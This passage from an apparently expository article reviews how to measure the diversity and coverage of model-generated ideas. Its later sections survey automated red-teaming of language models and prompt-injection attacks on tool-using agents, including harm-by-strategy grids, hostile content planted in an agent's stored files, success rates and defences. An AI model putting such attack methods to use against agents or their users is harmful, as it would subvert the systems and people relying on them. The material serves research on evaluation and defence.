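Claude used at least 150 more blocks in one long request than in separate requests, so it could use most of the blocks it had left out. Gemini's effective number of ideas also rose, but Gemini still left 153 blocks unused. It had combined roughly the same number of blocks in more ways. A single diversity score would show that both models improved, but not that Gemini's gaps remained.

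Random choice scored highest for variety, but variety alone doesn't make ideas useful. Artiles and colleagues had Claude write up ten ideas from each source and asked ten people with postgraduate degrees to rate them. Alien sampling and Claude tied at 4.03 for overall quality, followed by random choice at 3.75 and Gemini at 3.68. Ten ideas per source are too few to establish that one source is better than another. A company that sells tools for finding research ideas funded the work, and two of the researchers co-founded that company.

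Their test on later papers is more informative. Using only data from before 2025, they listed the 10,000 most coherent combinations out of about 1.14 million. The list included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But most of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. The 2025 papers contained 1,411 new combinations, and the list included 29 of them, against about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to low availability raised the number of new combinations found to 40 but reduced the total from 762 to 453. The scores therefore predict repeated combinations much better than new ones.

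### Human papers as a yardstick

Published papers leave out the many ideas that people discard before starting work, as well as those that fail or that reviewers reject, whereas the models' ideas in these comparisons were first attempts. People may also think of many bridge ideas but drop most of them. For selection alone to explain Chen and colleagues' result, people would have to start with as many bridge ideas as the models, and other ideas would have to be 6 to 13 times as likely as bridge ideas to be published. Selection that strong seems unlikely, but weaker selection could explain part of the gap. Rejected grant applications or researchers' notebooks would be a fairer comparison for the models' first ideas.

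Zhong and colleagues reduced one kind of selection by including preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. The papers in their sample still had another advantage over the proposals, because authors writing in 2026 could read work that came out that year, while the literature available to the agents stopped at the end of 2025.

Rewriting may also change the human ideas. Chen and colleagues prompted a model to extract each paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight. This could make a paper that mainly combines two methods sound like a precise fix to one of them. The models' own ideas did not go through the same extraction. Zhong and colleagues used one model and one prompt to summarise both papers and proposals, which is a better control. For the 49-cell grid, a few hundred model ideas could be run through the extraction step to check whether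 their labels change.

The human papers used as a reference may also become less independent of models over time. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 2026 papers were written with help from models, although people still decided to pursue and release the work. If models begin to supply the ideas too, human papers will contain more of the kinds of ideas that models tend to generate, and the measured gap will shrink even if the models have not improved. Using older papers avoids this problem, but they are more likely to be in a model's training data.

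The reference set also has coverage gaps. In the earlier example, none of the 100 safety proposals required a government to act. A reference set of machine learning papers might contain very few that do, so the empty row would look normal. The foundation would also need policy reports and proposed laws in its reference set. More papers from the same conferences would not help, because they would probably have the same gap.

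Alien sampling only partly overcomes these shared gaps. It learns coherence from combinations in existing papers, so it may give a low score to a sensible idea that departs from a field's habits. Its availability score is also incomplete, because researchers think of more ideas than they publish. Artiles and colleagues warn that the score cannot distinguish an idea nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons. In fields where research could cause serious harm, such as work on dangerous viruses, a cell in the human reference may be empty because researchers deliberately avoided it.

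## Whether more samples or different prompts reach the missing ideas

A model may leave out a kind of idea because it rarely produces it or because it cannot. Drawing more samples or changing the prompt can help show which. If the missing kind then appears, the model can produce it but tends not to. If it doesn't appear, the model may be unable to produce it, although some other prompt might still work.

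This test requires a measure that shows which kinds of ideas are present. Many studies report only mean pairwise distance, which can rise even when the same kinds of ideas are still missing.

### Ten times as many ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tried many ways to widen the range of a model's ideas on a single task. In 2021, before chatbots were common, 50 MBA students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write 200 more from the same instructions. On a flat map of the ideas divided into 35 squares, the students' ideas occupied 20 squares and GPT-4's occupied 16. Shoppers liked GPT-4's ideas better, and 35 of the 40 ideas they were most willing to buy came from the model.

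To see whether more samples would help, the researchers measured the distance from each student idea to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

The researchers did not report a human baseline for this test, but another of their figures sets an upper limit for one. The links in the student ideas' minimum spanning tree averaged 0.481, and the average distance from a student idea to its nearest student neighbour cannot exceed that. GPT-4o therefore needed about 1,000 ideas, and possibly more, to come as close to a typical student idea as the other 199 student ideas do.

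For the hardest idea, a distance of 0.711 is hardly a match, since two student ideas picked at random are about 0.77 apart. If each tenfold increase in samples kept reducing the distance by 0.051, GPT-4o would need roughly 40 million ideas to bring it down to 0.478. That extrapolation is unreliable because it rests on so few points, and statistical estimates of the kinds of ideas still unseen are a better guide to whether more sampling is worthwhile. But the two rates suggest that extra samples mostly land near ideas the model already has. Zhong and colleagues' larger sets of research proposals also levelled off well below the human level.

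More samples brought GPT-4o's ideas closer to the human ideas, which is better evidence of reaching missing ideas than a rise in average distance. But the researchers did not sort the ideas into kinds, so the result does not show that any missing kind appeared.

### Other models and other prompts

The team measured its other remedies by mean pairwise distance alone. Each row of this table describes a set of 100 product ideas:

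| Source of the ideas | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o after reading a Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
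| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

Most of the later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but the reasoning model o3-mini produced the least varied of all because a large share of its ideas were desk organizers. The newest model in the comparison came out in February 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current models.

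Mixing ideas from four companies' models did about as well as the students. Terwiesch and colleagues recommend this as an easy strategy, but GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four, scored 0.756 by itself, and mixing added only 0.007 to that. The main advantage of mixing may be that users don't have to know in advance which model is best.

In each persona session, the team had the model imitate a student, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. The constraints were requirements such as folding flat enough to fit in an envelope. Personas and constraints both raised the distance much more than the sonnets did, so a random addition to the prompt seems to help most when it is relevant to the task. The step-by-step prompt, which had the model draft ideas and then make them more different from each other, gave a smaller gain.

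Asking GPT-4o to make each idea bolder made the ideas more alike, because many of the revised products acquired the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. Stranger personas, such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud, also produced less variety than ordinary students did. On the map, the ideas from these personas were farther from the students' ideas, but they formed new clusters in areas where students had proposed little. A prompt can therefore change a model's output a lot without bringing it closer to the missing ideas.

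None of these prompts or mixtures has been through the nearest-idea test that the team used for larger samples. The evidence for them is a higher average distance, which does not show whether they reached the hardest student ideas.

### Where a session starts and how it continues

The last row of the table shows less variety than might be expected from 100 fresh sessions. Deng, Brucks and Toubia offer an explanation in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so different people start with different ideas. A model has learned from millions of people, but every session draws on the same pooled knowledge and tends to begin with the same likely ideas. In a long session, the model can see its earlier ideas and avoid them.

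The second mechanism they describe is *fixation*, in which early ideas restrict later ones. A model generates each word based on the text so far, so if its first idea is a fitness tracker, later ideas are more likely to involve sensors and progress charts. Psychologists have studied fixation in people for decades.

To measure both mechanisms, the researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one idea at a time, and ran 99 GPT-4o sessions in the same way. A language model labelled each idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. This gives 28 categories and 810 possible combinations.

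GPT-4o sessions started from more similar ideas than people did. In random groups of ten people, the ten first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 in groups of ten GPT-4o sessions. A more fixated session adds new categories more slowly, but people and GPT-4o both added about 1.02 per idea, out of a possible 3. GPT-4o was therefore no more fixated than a typical person, and its disadvantage came from the shared starting point.

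### Personas that fill missing categories

If sessions start from points too close together, giving each one a different persona should help by spreading them out. Deng and colleagues compared two sets of 99 personas. One contained well-known figures in the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Fitbit. The other was drawn at random from a public collection and included an award-winning ink chemist and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

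They also tested a step-by-step prompt against fixation. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then wrote a sentence about each. The researchers repeated the experiment with two newer models, testing GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Each entry in the table gives the number of categories first and the number of cells second, from up to 990 ideas:

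| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 / 89 | 18 / 63 | 19 / 68 |
| Step by step | 27 / 162 | 23 / 135 | 25 / 144 |
| Fitness-business personas | 27 / 164 | 27 / 196 | 27 / 172 |
| Random personas | 27 / 208 | 28 / 215 | 27 / 198 |
| Random personas, step by step | 28 / 264 | 28 / 274 | 27 / 263 |

People filled all 28 categories and 208 cells, so any category that a new prompt adds is one that people had used and the model had missed. Random personas added at least four such categories for GPT-4o, eight for GPT-5.6 Sol and ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no increase in the number of ideas. The models could therefore produce ideas in these categories but did not do so under the original prompt. The added categories are much stronger evidence that a prompt reaches missing ideas than a higher average distance between ideas would be.

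GPT-4o with random personas filled 208 cells, as many as people did, but not necessarily the same ones. The ordinary prompt had left at least 119 of these cells empty. Without a count of the overlap with the human cells, it is unclear how many of the newly filled cells were coverage gaps, meaning combinations that people had proposed and the ordinary prompt had missed.

Some categories may also appear filled only because ideas were mislabelled. Two labelling models agreed on 77% of the labels, so some of the 990 ideas could be in the wrong category. Random personas still raised GPT-4o from 24 categories to 28 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling, so the pattern does not depend on one labeller. A person would still need to check any category that contains a single idea. The experiments also did not measure the quality of the ideas.

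With an ordinary prompt, both newer models covered fewer categories than GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas in each session were especially similar, with ten of them covering an average of only 4.2 categories. Ten ideas in a single cell would cover three categories, so most of these sessions must have opened with nearly the same product. The researchers suggest that training for reliability and instruction following may lead newer models to favor the same likely first ideas, but they did not test this explanation.

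This seems to contradict the improvement that Terwiesch and colleagues found in later models. The task format may explain part of the difference, because their models wrote long lists in a single session while the fitness study combined 99 short lists. The studies also cover different models and use different measures. To learn how a current model behaves, a team has to test it in the format the team plans to use.

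### The cost of a persona

Personas spread out the starting points but made fixation worse. GPT-4o sessions with a random persona added 0.88 new categories per idea, compared with 1.02 without one, probably because the persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea. The step-by-step prompt raised the rate to 1.35 without a persona and 1.07 with one. That prompt had only a small effect on first ideas, which fits the claim that starting points and fixation are separate problems.

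The procedure helped the model, but people who followed a similar one gained nothing from it. In samples of 83 people, those who revised a list of short ideas filled 184 cells, while those who wrote their ideas one at a time filled 196. This comparison matters because many studies give special help only to the model before comparing it with people.

However, the step-by-step prompt both had the model plan ten short titles together, instead of writing complete ideas one after another, and told it to revise them. To test revision alone, the researchers took GPT-4o's finished ideas from the ordinary sessions and asked for bolder and more distinct versions. In samples of 83 sessions, this raised the number of cells only from 85 to 103, compared with 152 for the full step-by-step procedure, and left the number of categories at 23. Planning short titles together seems to matter more than an instruction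 to revise, and only the full procedure filled categories that had been empty.

The choice of personas affects what the result means. Suppose the foundation wants to know why none of the 100 safety proposals requires government action. If it tells the model to write as a legislator, it has practically asked for such proposals. A hundred randomly chosen personas are a fairer test of whether government proposals appear when sessions have different starting points.

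### Temperature, probabilities and planned directions

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to try for more variety. In the fitness study, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories GPT-4o covered from 22 to 23 and the number of cells from 89 to 97. The baseline differs from the table by one category because the team relabelled the ideas. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled to classify. The one extra category could be a labelling error, so there is little sign that a higher temperature reaches the missing categories.

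*Verbalized sampling* asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. Asking for a range of answers can bring out less typical ones, because a request for one answer tends to produce the most typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method, found that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. They measured diversity by the distance between embeddings, so the gain does not show that any missing kind of story appeared.

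Another approach is to have the model plan before it writes. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten tested this in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, where "anchorless" means the model does not see earlier ideas. In one request, the model named five broad directions for a task. It then wrote 30 answers per direction, each in a separate request. The tasks were short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects.

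The researchers combined this plan with an instruction to stand out from other likely answers. Compared with an ordinary prompt, this raised mean pairwise distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruction alone raised it by only 0.04 to 0.06, but needed almost no extra text processing. For GPT-5.4, showing the model three earlier answers and asking for something different worked as well as the plan, but it needed 3.7 times as much text processing as the ordinary prompt, compared with 1.6 times for the plan.

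The team also grouped each task's answers into 12 or 15 regions and calculated the normalised entropy over them. With the plan and the instruction, about seven answers matched the entropy of all 150 answers to the ordinary prompt. The answers were therefore spread much more evenly over the regions, but the team did not report how much of the gain came from reaching new regions.

A more basic limitation is that the regions came entirely from the models' own answers, so any kind of story that none of the three models wrote has no region. The planned directions have the same weakness, because the model names them itself. The gain in spread is large and takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it closes gaps relative to human work.

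### Groups of agents that talk to each other

Some systems have several AI agents discuss a problem to produce more varied ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 10,000 research proposals from such groups. The agents took roles, such as sceptic or senior expert, and talked for several rounds. An editor then turned each discussion into one proposal. Each kind of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics.

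Groups of early-career researchers with no senior member had the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08, equivalent to about eight completely different ideas. Groups of experts from different fields had the least varied, at 4.65. This is surprising because different personas helped in the fitness study. A likely reason is that each persona in that study wrote its own ideas, whereas a discussion blends several roles into one proposal, and similar mixtures of roles lead to similar compromises.

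Groups led by a senior expert gave proposals about as uniform as those from groups with no roles. But when all the agents spoke as equals, senior personas gave more varied proposals than junior ones, so the team concludes that expertise narrows the range when it comes with a hierarchy. The expert groups scored higher for overall quality (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88 for the early-career groups), so a user who read only one proposal would probably prefer theirs.

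Adding agents increased diversity very little. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups in which more of the agents could communicate with each other converged sooner.

Over successive rounds, the ideas within a single discussion spread further apart while the group settled on a general direction. Someone who followed only one discussion would see growing variety without knowing that the other 49 were moving toward similar proposals.

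These results compare groups by the similarity of their proposals, without a grid or a human reference set. They show that the way agents interact can make a pool of ideas more repetitive, but not which kinds of proposal disappear. Sorting the 50 proposals on a topic into grid cells, alongside 50 that single agents wrote separately, would show which kinds the discussions lost.

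## What grid searches have found in red-team attacks

Many studies of prompts and agent groups compare ideas by similarity, but red teams have sorted attacks into grids since 2024. A judge can also decide whether each attack drew an unsafe response from the target, an outcome that ideas lack. Coverage of a grid can therefore mean the share of cells that hold any attack or the share that hold a successful one, and researchers publish both figures, often under the same name.

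### Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, or ways of presenting a request. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack. In each round, the search picks a stored attack and a different cell, favouring cells whose current attack is weak. One language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, and the target model responds to it. A judge model compares this response with the target's response to the cell's current attack, and the attack that drew the less safe response stays in the cell. The judge votes several times with the order of the responses swapped, because a model may prefer a response for its position.

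The researchers assign each attack to a cell before it is written, for three reasons. A classifier that sorted finished attacks could make mistakes, the model that writes the attacks might otherwise neglect whole categories, and the search can skip cells that already hold strong attacks. Neglecting whole categories would be a coverage gap, and assigning cells hides it, so full coverage of this grid is weak evidence that the model would cover every category on its own.

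The attack success rate is more useful here. Because each of the 100 cells holds one attack, the rate equals the share of cells with a successful attack. After 2,000 rounds it was about 92% for two Llama models and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These targets are long out of date, but the way the team counted successes still matters. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response as a success. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted a response only if it violated the cell's own risk category. Neither checked the cell's other label, attack style.

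Whether a cell counts as successful also depends on the target model. Attacks that the search developed against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

The results also depend on the judge. A second grid crossed ten categories of cyberattack with ten prompt lengths. An automatic judge counted all 100 cells as successes for each of four targets, while human experts counted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

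### Near-copies and short questions

The near-copy filter described earlier rejected about 24% of Rainbow Teaming's rewrites. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search without it, a strong attack could spread across the grid with few changes. The attack success rate rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the attacks in a set share, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Compression, which shrinks repetitive text more, reduced the filtered archive by a factor of 3.1 and the unfiltered one by a factor of 6.4.

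The unfiltered archive has more successful cells, 99 against 92, but it is also far more repetitive. A count of successful cells therefore needs a measure of repetition beside it. Self-BLEU only partly meets this need, because rewording an attack lowers the score even when the kind of attack stays the same.

The team also searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answered wrongly, on a grid of topic, question word and length. Building on stored questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the generator wrote every question from scratch. The from-scratch version missed short questions in particular, probably because a model tends to write new questions of ordinary length, while a search can shorten a stored question repeatedly.

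Length also differs from the other axes because a program can count it. A long question is counted as long even if the instruction asked for a short one, which may be why this grid had empty cells while the risk-and-style grid had none. The 97% includes questions that the target answered correctly, so it measures the first kind of coverage, not the second.

### Several attacks in each cell

Rainbow Teaming discards a good attack when it finds a better one for the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept the two axes but stored every attack that a judge model rated more than 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe response. Against Ministral 8B, it collected about 10,400 attacks, while Rainbow Teaming ended with 100.

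The larger number averages about 100 attacks per cell on a grid of 100, but a few cells could hold most of them, so it does not show better coverage. The researchers also compared variety of wording, using 1 minus self-BLEU, and found the two methods about equal at 0.84. Self-BLEU is slow to compute for large sets, so they calculated it on only the strongest attack from each cell, which leaves out about 99% of what the search collected.

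Dang and colleagues' fairest comparison of RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming also uses one attack per cell. On one set of starting prompts, RainbowPlus had a success rate of 95.55% against Ministral 8B, and Rainbow Teaming had 54.36%. On another set and target, Rainbow Teaming had only 2.84%, although its inventors had reported at least 90% on every model they attacked. Dang and colleagues chose different targets, used a small model to write the attacks and ran half as many rounds. A baseline's success rate can evidently depend on the setup as much as on the method, so reusing a figure from another paper is risky.

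### Attackers trained for particular cells

Wang and colleagues used the grid of 154 risk-and-style cells described earlier, with measured labels. They trained four attacker models and divided the attack styles among them. Every 400 training steps, they reassigned the styles, giving each model the ones it produced most often. This table shows coverage of the same grid against three targets:

| Source of the attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
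|---|---|---|---|
| Public test prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Ruby Teaming is a later version of Rainbow Teaming that stores earlier successes. GFlowNets trains an attacker using the distances between the attacks' embeddings, but not the grid's cells. It left at least a fifth of the grid empty, which supports the team's argument against relying on text distances.

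Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% to 66% of this grid, although it fills its own grid by construction. Some of the shortfall probably comes from attacks that did not match their prescribed cell, and some from the larger number of cells. The public test prompts, which the team used as starting material, missed almost nine in ten cells.

Labeling each example attack with its cell during training accounts for part of the gain. Before any training by reward, the team trained attackers to imitate example attacks, with and without these labels. The labels raised coverage by 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the target and the training method.

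The 98% coverage on Gemma 2 9B counts every filled cell, whether or not the attack worked. Each attack's score, from 0 to 1, reflects how likely the judge considers the response to be unsafe. The scores added up to a QD-score of 93.9 over about 151 filled cells, an average of 0.62, so some cells must hold weak or failed attacks. Coverage this high is also a poor way to tell methods apart. Five settings of the same method covered 96% to 99% of the grid, while their QD-scores ranged from 87.3 to 99.6.

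GPT-4.1 labelled the attack styles both during training and in the final count, so the attackers could have learned to fit its labelling in particular. The team therefore relabelled the styles with a model not used in training. The method's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10%, about as much as those of GFlowNets, and it kept its lead. The team checked only QD-scores this way, so the coverage figures still depend on GPT-4.1's labels.

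### A grid of strategies

A safety team that wants to fix weaknesses needs cells with clear names. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses a program that builds each attack from a recipe, so no classifier is needed to identify the attack's strategy and text encoding. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length make 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them (16.7%) and found hardly any new ones after about round 20 of 30.

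Mitra compared four target models but ran no other search on the same grid, so it is hard to say whether 36 cells is few. The budget was small, at no more than 900 attacks per target. A recipe's template and encoding also largely determine how long the text will be, so some of the 180 empty cells may be impossible to fill.

The 16.7% counts cells that hold any attack, successful or not. MAP-Elites stores any attack that lands in an empty cell, so the search filled cells for Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though none of the attacks obtained a compliant response. Coverage by successful attacks was therefore zero for that target. The judge only looked for typical refusal phrases and was wrong on about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. Most of these errors were ambiguous answers treated as refusals, and none were refusals mistaken for compliance.

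### Searching without a grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replaced fixed cells with groups that form during the search. They tried two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model's estimate of whether each text implies the other. They also tried two grouping rules. The first adds an attack to a group if it is close to the group's best member. The second links any attacks that are close to each other, so a long chain can become one group even if its ends have little in common.

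Before running any searches, they applied the four combinations to the same 3,139 attacks with the same similarity cut-off:

| Similarity measure and grouping rule | Number of groups | Grouped attacks in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, closeness to the best member | 356 | 6% |
| Embeddings, chains | 167 | 14% |
| Implication, closeness to the best member | 463 | 2% |
| Implication, chains | 10 | 96% |

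The same attacks formed between 10 and 463 groups. The last row also required more neighbours before a group could form. With implication and chains, about 81% of the grouped attacks were off their group's topic.

They then ran ten searches of 2,000 attacks for each combination. The two chain versions tied for the highest median score, 0.80, though one typically ended with 55 groups and the other with two. A search with no groups scored 0.60. Scores varied too much between runs to show that chains are better than the other rule. The highest-scoring attacks differed more clearly. With embeddings and chains, 21 groups had a top-scoring member, and they covered 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 ungrouped attacks scored as high but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt.

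Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups does not measure diversity, and recommend reporting scores, group structure, variety and topic coverage together. These groups, like regions drawn from a model's own answers, can never be empty, so they cannot reveal a gap. The researchers traced one version's attacks back to a fixed list, the 50 prompts that started every search, and could therefore see that it had narrowed to seven topics.

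### Pairings of harm and strategy for agents

Much of the work in late 2026 concerns agents, which use tools such as email and file storage to carry out tasks. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) crossed nine kinds of harm with 12 attack strategies, for 108 pairings. They also separated two stages: getting hostile content into an agent's stored files, and having content already stored there cause harm later.

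Their generator receives regular summaries of the pairings it has underused and the patterns it has overused. The researchers say that without this guidance, a generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the guided search filled more than 65 pairings for the first stage and more than 95 for the second, and both totals were still growing. The second stage may have filled more pairings partly because its attempts succeeded more than twice as often (46.1% against 20.1%), which gave it more successes to sort.

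The team assembled a fixed benchmark of 330 cases from the results, covering 100 of the 108 pairings (93%). Each case had to succeed against a test agent to qualify, so a pairing counts as covered only if at least one attack succeeded. The other checks confirm that a case is complete, that the agent will encounter the hostile content and that the harm has not already happened. No check confirms that an attack uses its assigned strategy, so the strategy in a case's label may differ from the one the attack uses.

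### A taxonomy that both guides and measures the search

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a single axis, the way an attacker constructs the hidden text. A published taxonomy divides this axis into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each task, the paper's program, AutoPI, writes one attack per sub-technique and then up to three variants of each failed attack, stopping at the first success. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful attack uses it.

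On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques against Qwen3.6-35B. The best of three rival attackers covered 22 techniques and 48 sub-techniques. With equal compute, a rival called CtH succeeded on 84.1% of the tasks, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI, but it covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes used the same one.

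AutoPI has an advantage in this count because the same taxonomy guides its search and measures the result. To reduce this advantage, the researchers labelled every attacker's successes afterwards from the text alone, ignoring the technique AutoPI had targeted. They also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and the best rival 20.4, so the lead shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. On embedding-based measures, which do not use the taxonomy, AutoPI led only when the comparison left out tasks that a standard ready-made attack could already break.

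One attack can also count towards several techniques. On a second benchmark with 41 tasks, PIMiner, another rival, combined about five techniques in each successful attack, while AutoPI combined fewer than two. In small samples of equal size, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8. With so few attacks, the coverage figures mainly reflect how many techniques each attacker puts into a single attack.

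### Counting vulnerabilities without a denominator

ASPIRE, the system that He and colleagues built to find weaknesses in agents, counts combinations of harmful consequence, method and the place where the agent encountered the hostile content. A combination counts after one successful test. The search proposes new methods and consequences for each agent, so there is no complete list of combinations and the total can't be expressed as a percentage. Of the three labels, place and consequence are fairly reliable, because the program chooses where to put the content and fixed rules check whether the consequence occurred.

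ASPIRE divides the work between a component that looks for new vulnerabilities and one that follows up promising leads. Working alone, the exploring component found 81 combinations and had a success rate of 40.0%, while the follow-up component found only 24 but had a success rate of 45.5%. Together they found 96. If each component kept its usual allowance of tests when working alone, the two together had twice as many tests as either one. This could explain some of the increase from 81 to 96, but not the difference between 81 and 24.

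The team also calculated normalised entropy for each axis separately, which shows where a search has narrowed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the tests instead of the larger Gemini 3.7 Flash, entropy hardly changed for methods (from 0.775 to 0.768) but fell from 0.903 to 0.593 for consequences. The smaller model spread its tests across methods about as evenly as the larger one, but concentrated them on fewer kinds of harm.

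Counting combinations can change which defence looks best. The defence PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another, MELON, lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5%. PI-Guard seems to have blocked more repetitions of the same weaknesses.

### Cells that stay empty as samples grow

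AutoPI's results show that a coverage curve can level off while some of the remaining cells are still possible. In a second version, the program skipped the taxonomy and kept rewriting one ready-made attack. It had covered 20 techniques by attempt 100 on each task and added none in the next 500. The version that worked through the taxonomy had covered 24 by attempt 100 and reached 31 by attempt 529.

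The two versions together covered 32 techniques, so at least 12 of the 14 that the first version missed work against this target. The first version's curve was flat because rewriting one attack keeps the search near that attack. Mitra's curve also levelled off, but without a second search on the same grid, it is unclear whether the target or the search was responsible.

The rival attackers succeeded with the three techniques that the taxonomy version of AutoPI never made work. All 34 techniques therefore worked for at least one attacker, so none of the gaps at that level reflected a real strength of the target. The 54 sub-techniques without a success are harder to interpret. AutoPI stops at the first success on each task, so on the easier tasks it never tried the sub-techniques late in its order. The researchers warn that a sub-technique may lack a success only because it comes late.

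ASPIRE's reports are more informative than a two-colour grid because they separate confirmed vulnerabilities, partial successes, failures and untested combinations. He et al. record the step where a failed attack stalled, such as the agent never reading the hostile content, so that a later test can start there. They do not treat the failure as proof of security. A coverage percentage counts a cell as empty whether 50 attempts failed there or none were made, although the two cases call for different work.

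### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study | What the grid lists | Source of the labels | What fills a cell | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues, trivia questions | Topic, question word and length | Mostly prescribed | Any question | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | 154 pairs of risk and style | Judge models | Any attack | 96% to 98% |
| Mitra | 216 combinations of strategy, encoding and length | The attack's recipe | Any attack | 17% |
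| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 108 pairs of harm and strategy | Prescribed | A successful attack | 93% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 34 techniques | Labelled afterwards | A successful attack | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Open-ended combinations | Search program and outcome checks | A successful attack | 96 found, no percentage |

The size of the cells alone can reverse a ranking by coverage, so the attacks in the second row are not necessarily the most complete, nor those in the third the least. AutoPI's successes cover 100% of the taxonomy's classes, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques. The benchmark from Li and colleagues covers 93% of its pairings, but 300 of its cases also fall into ten combinations of stage and type of stored file. Crossing those combinations with the pairings would make 1,080 cells, and 300 cases could fill at most 28% of them.

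The choice of target affects coverage by successful attacks just as much. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant model that Damianakis and Psounis attacked, AutoPI covered nine techniques (26%) instead of 31 (91%). It succeeded on only 6 of 97 tasks, and because it had so few successes, the researchers counted a technique only if all three labelling models agreed. The generator was the same, so the drop came from the stronger target, the smaller sample and the stricter counting.

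Comparisons within a single study are much safer, because Wang and colleagues put every method on one grid with one set of labels, and so did Damianakis and Psounis. To compare generators from different papers, someone would have to collect each generator's attacks, run them against the same target, sample the same number of successful attacks from each generator, and use one classifier to sort them into the same cells.

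## Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

A cell can be empty because nobody generated enough ideas. GPT-4o's product ideas were still getting closer to the students' ideas when Terwiesch and colleagues stopped at 1,000, but that trend does not show how many kinds were left to find. Ecologists have methods for estimating this. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how, in the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip might find. His question became known as the unseen-species problem, and it applies to anything that people can sort into kinds. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a famous case in which Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's known works as the sample and his words as the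 species.

Suppose the foundation asks a model for 500 safety proposals, each in a fresh session with the same prompt, and sorts them into a grid of 200 cells. The proposals fill 120 cells, so coverage is 60%. Of the filled cells, 30 hold exactly one proposal (f₁ = 30) and 15 hold exactly two (f₂ = 15). These two counts contain most of the information about how many kinds remain unseen.

### The chance that the next idea is new

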